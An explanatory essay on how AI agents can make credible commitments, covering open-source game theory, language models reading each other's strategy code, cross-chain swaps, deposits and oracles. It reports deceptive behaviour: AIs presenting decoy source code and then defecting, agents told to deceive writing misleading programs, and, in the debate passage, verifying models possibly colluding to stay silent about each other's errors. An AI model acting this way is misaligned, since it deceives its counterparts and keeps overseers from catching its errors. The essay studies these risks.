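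Small changes in the rule can reverse the result. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) compare Critch's program, which they call DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. CupodBot sounds friendlier because it cooperates by default.

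In their proof system, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two words swapped, so two CupodBots do the opposite of what two DupocBots do. Two DupocBots with a high enough limit cooperate, so two CupodBots with the same limit defect.

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, the same symmetry means that exactly one of them cooperates. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so the cooperator must be CupodBot, which gets nothing. Duclaux and colleagues checked these arguments in Lean and report that the one about this pairing settles a question earlier researchers had left open.

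### Is this the program that will decide?

Nisan Stiennon raises the most basic objection in a comment on the blog post *Proof of Collusion*. An AI could write DupocBot and present it to another AI as its own source code. The second AI would check the code, correctly prove how DupocBot behaves, and cooperate, but the first would then ignore DupocBot and defect.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, then letting players read each other's programs doesn't change the game's stable outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still defect.

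Hardware attestation could show Ben which program Ann is running, but the program must also control the outcome. If Ann can overrule it or send the payment from another account, Ben learns little about what she will do from reading it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that someone may modify a program after the other side has inspected it.

The other objection is that nobody can prove much about the programs that matter most. FairBot is a few lines long, but a language model has billions of weights, and no known method can prove how a large model will act in every situation. Testing doesn't solve this problem because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, a player whose program has been tested on some inputs can change its behavior on all the others without being noticed.

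Even ordinary code is hard to analyse if its author wants to hide something. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) says that formally verifying an opponent's program is, in general, "hopeless in practice". In a 2013 tournament, people could enter any program, and each program received its opponent's code. According to Glass, the top three programs ignored that code and played at random.

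### Language models that read each other's code

If a language model can write a short program to act for it, the model doesn't have to prove anything about itself. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code.

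That result is impressive, but the programs came from a public library and were not written to fool anyone. A receiver who relies on a model to judge a stranger's code should expect more errors than this, because a stranger can rewrite a deceptive program until the model approves it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round game, each agent could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive were the only ones that often wrote programs meant to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

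The programs mostly stopped analysing their opponents' code after the first game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules, such as copying the other player's last move. These rules work because the players meet repeatedly, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reading code would produce cooperation between strangers who meet once.

Glass used short plain-language documents as strategies instead of code. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads two of them and decides whether the first would split a sum of money with the second or keep it all. One strategy, "Mirror", shares with any strategy that would share with it. In the first tournament, seven of the eight other strategies shared with Mirror. Four strategies shared with the one that always shares, and one shared with the one that never shares. Mirror finished first, and the strategy that never shares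 finished last.

When Mirror meets itself, its rule is satisfied whether both copies share the money or both keep it. FairBot avoids this circularity through Löb's theorem, but Mirror relied on the model's judgement, and the model chose to share. The design also assumes away Stiennon's objection, because the model applies the document that everyone has read. Outside the tournament, somebody would have to make the agents obey their documents.

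Duclaux and colleagues varied how much simulated programs could learn about each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and found that the programs cooperated more when they could learn more. They regard this partly as a warning, because debate between two AI models works only if each exposes the other's errors, and models that could verify each other's promises might agree to stay silent about them.

### Contracts between AI agents

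*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. Without any of them, all six models tested defected in one-off dilemmas. Contracts and mediators worked best, where a mediator plays on behalf of any agent that hands over its decision. Repeated play worked much less well when the agents kept changing partners.

In these experiments, a contract is an agreement to pay each other depending on what each does. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will pay the cooperator 2 points. If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating. She does better to cooperate in both cases, even if she doesn't trust Ben.

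The experiment's software made the payments automatically. Strangers need another way to enforce payments, and a blockchain can sometimes provide it. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can run programs, called smart contracts, that hold assets and release them under fixed conditions.

### Swapping two assets without trusting the other side

*Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) gives the example of Alice, who owns guilders, and Bob, who owns florins. Each currency has its own ledger. They want to trade, but whoever pays first risks getting nothing in return. If Alice wants 100 of Bob's florins for 100 guilders, a hash-locked swap lets them trade as follows:

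1. Alice picks a long random secret and computes its hash. On Monday at noon, she locks 100 guilders in a smart contract on the guilder ledger. It will pay Bob if he supplies the secret before Wednesday noon, and otherwise return the guilders to Alice.
2. Bob reads this contract and copies the hash. He locks 100 florins in a contract on the florin ledger, which will pay Alice if she supplies the secret before Tuesday noon, and otherwise return the florins to him.
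3. Alice checks Bob's contract, sends it the secret and receives the florins. Everyone can now read the secret on the florin ledger.
4. Bob copies the secret, sends it to Alice's contract and receives the guilders.

Neither contract can read the other ledger, but each only has to hash one message and compare the result with the hash it already stores. Alice can't collect the florins without publishing the message Bob needs to collect the guilders.

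| What happens | Alice ends up with | Bob ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Both complete the swap | florins | guilders |
| Bob never locks his florins | guilders | florins |
| Alice never reveals the secret | guilders | florins |
| Alice reveals it, but Bob misses his deadline | both | nothing |

Bob's contract must expire before Alice's, even though it is created later. If the guilder contract expired on Tuesday and the florin contract on Wednesday, Alice could take back her guilders after Tuesday's deadline and then use the secret to collect the florins. If both expired at noon on Tuesday, she could reveal the secret a few seconds before noon and leave Bob no time to use it. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (2018) therefore requires a gap between the deadlines long enough for Bob to notice the secret and get his own message onto the ledger.

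The two still have to trust the contracts' code and the computers that run the ledgers. *Survey of Crosschain Communications Protocols* (2020) notes that the computers that add records to a ledger have limited influence over when a contract expires. If they kept Bob's message off the guilder ledger until Wednesday afternoon, he would lose everything.

### The free option

Alice is never obliged to finish the swap. Once Bob has locked his florins, she can wait until almost Tuesday noon to see what happens to the price. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (Mazumdar, 2022) compares her position to a call option, the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. Unlike a normal option buyer, Alice pays nothing for this right.

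Suppose 100 guilders and 100 florins are both worth 100 dollars on Monday. On Tuesday, the guilders are still worth 100 dollars, but the florins are equally likely to be worth 110 or 90. If the florins are worth 110, Alice completes the swap and gains 10 dollars. If they are worth 90, she does nothing and gets her guilders back. On average she gains 5 dollars, and Bob loses 5.

Alice could pay Bob that 5 dollars in advance. *Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) lists this remedy and several others, including splitting the trade into many very small swaps. With twenty swaps of 5 florins each, Bob could stop as soon as Alice let one lapse. A shorter deadline also makes the option less valuable, but it gives both sides less time to deal with a slow ledger.

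Mazumdar's remedy is for both sides to lock an extra deposit along with the assets they are trading. A side that stalls loses its deposit to the other, but either side can cancel if it no longer likes the deal. The ledger can enforce this penalty because it can check whether the secret arrived in time.

### How large a deposit must be

The same idea can support other promises. The sender locks a deposit and loses it if somebody establishes that it broke its word. If the sender cares only about money and keeps what it gained from the breach, the deposit is large enough when

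chance that somebody establishes the breach × deposit ≥ gain from the breach.

If an agent could gain 100 dollars by breaking a promise and there is an 80% chance that someone would prove the breach, the deposit must be at least 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 dollars.

| Chance that somebody establishes the breach | Smallest sufficient deposit for a gain of 100 dollars |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 dollars |
| 80% | 125 dollars |
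| 50% | 200 dollars |
| 10% | 1,000 dollars |
| 1% | 10,000 dollars |

The deposit must be larger if the judge sometimes punishes honest agents. If an agent that keeps its promise has a 5% chance of losing the deposit, breaking the promise adds only 75 percentage points to that risk. The deposit must then be at least 100 ÷ 0.75, or about 133 dollars, and an honest agent loses almost 7 dollars on average each time it makes a promise. If the judge is equally likely to punish honest and dishonest agents, no deposit is large enough.

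The receiver also has to know how much the sender could gain by breaking a promise. Suppose a breach is usually worth 100 dollars, but once in a thousand promises it is worth a million. An agent with a deposit of 125 dollars can keep its word 999 times and break it when a breach is worth a million. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that penalties fall short when payoffs are this uneven, and mention incidents in which somebody exploited such an imbalance to cause a loss of 20 million dollars. They contrast penalties with cryptographic guarantees, which prevent breaches but are slower and harder to build.

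### Who says that the promise was broken?

A smart contract can act only on what is on its ledger, but some broken promises can be proved entirely from messages. If a general puts up a deposit and promises to sign only one order, anyone who receives two conflicting orders signed by the general can send both to the contract. The contract checks the signatures and takes the deposit, and nobody has to trust the person who submitted the orders.

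But if an agent promises to deliver a parcel or to keep a customer's data secret, somebody has to report to the ledger whether it did. Programmers call a source of such reports an oracle. Sun and colleagues make the general point that a commitment can be perfectly binding and still rest on inputs that don't reflect the state of the world.

The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 lists several kinds of checker that could report on an agent's work: parties that rerun the job and stake money on their answer, programs that check zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation, attested hardware, and trusted judges. Rerunning and proofs suit computations, but neither can show that a parcel arrived. The agent's owner or operator requests the check and chooses the checker, so a favourable report is only as reliable as that checker. The standard leaves penalties to other systems.

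Checkers can put up deposits too, but then somebody has to establish that a checker lied. Suppose five checkers vote on whether an agent broke its promise, and anyone in the minority loses 50 dollars. An agent about to lose 125 dollars could bribe three of them with just 10 dollars each. Those three would form the majority and keep both their deposits and the bribes. The two honest checkers would lose 50 dollars each. Choosing the checkers at random after the dispute begins would make them harder to bribe, as would letting the loser appeal to a larger group.

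Whoever decides must also know what the agents agreed to. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiate their own contracts, in forms that range from ordinary language to code. A machine can apply a contract written in code without interpreting it, but only to facts that somebody has reported in the right form. A contract in ordinary language can require an agent to summarise a document "carefully", but a person or a model must then read the summary and decide whether the agent was careful.
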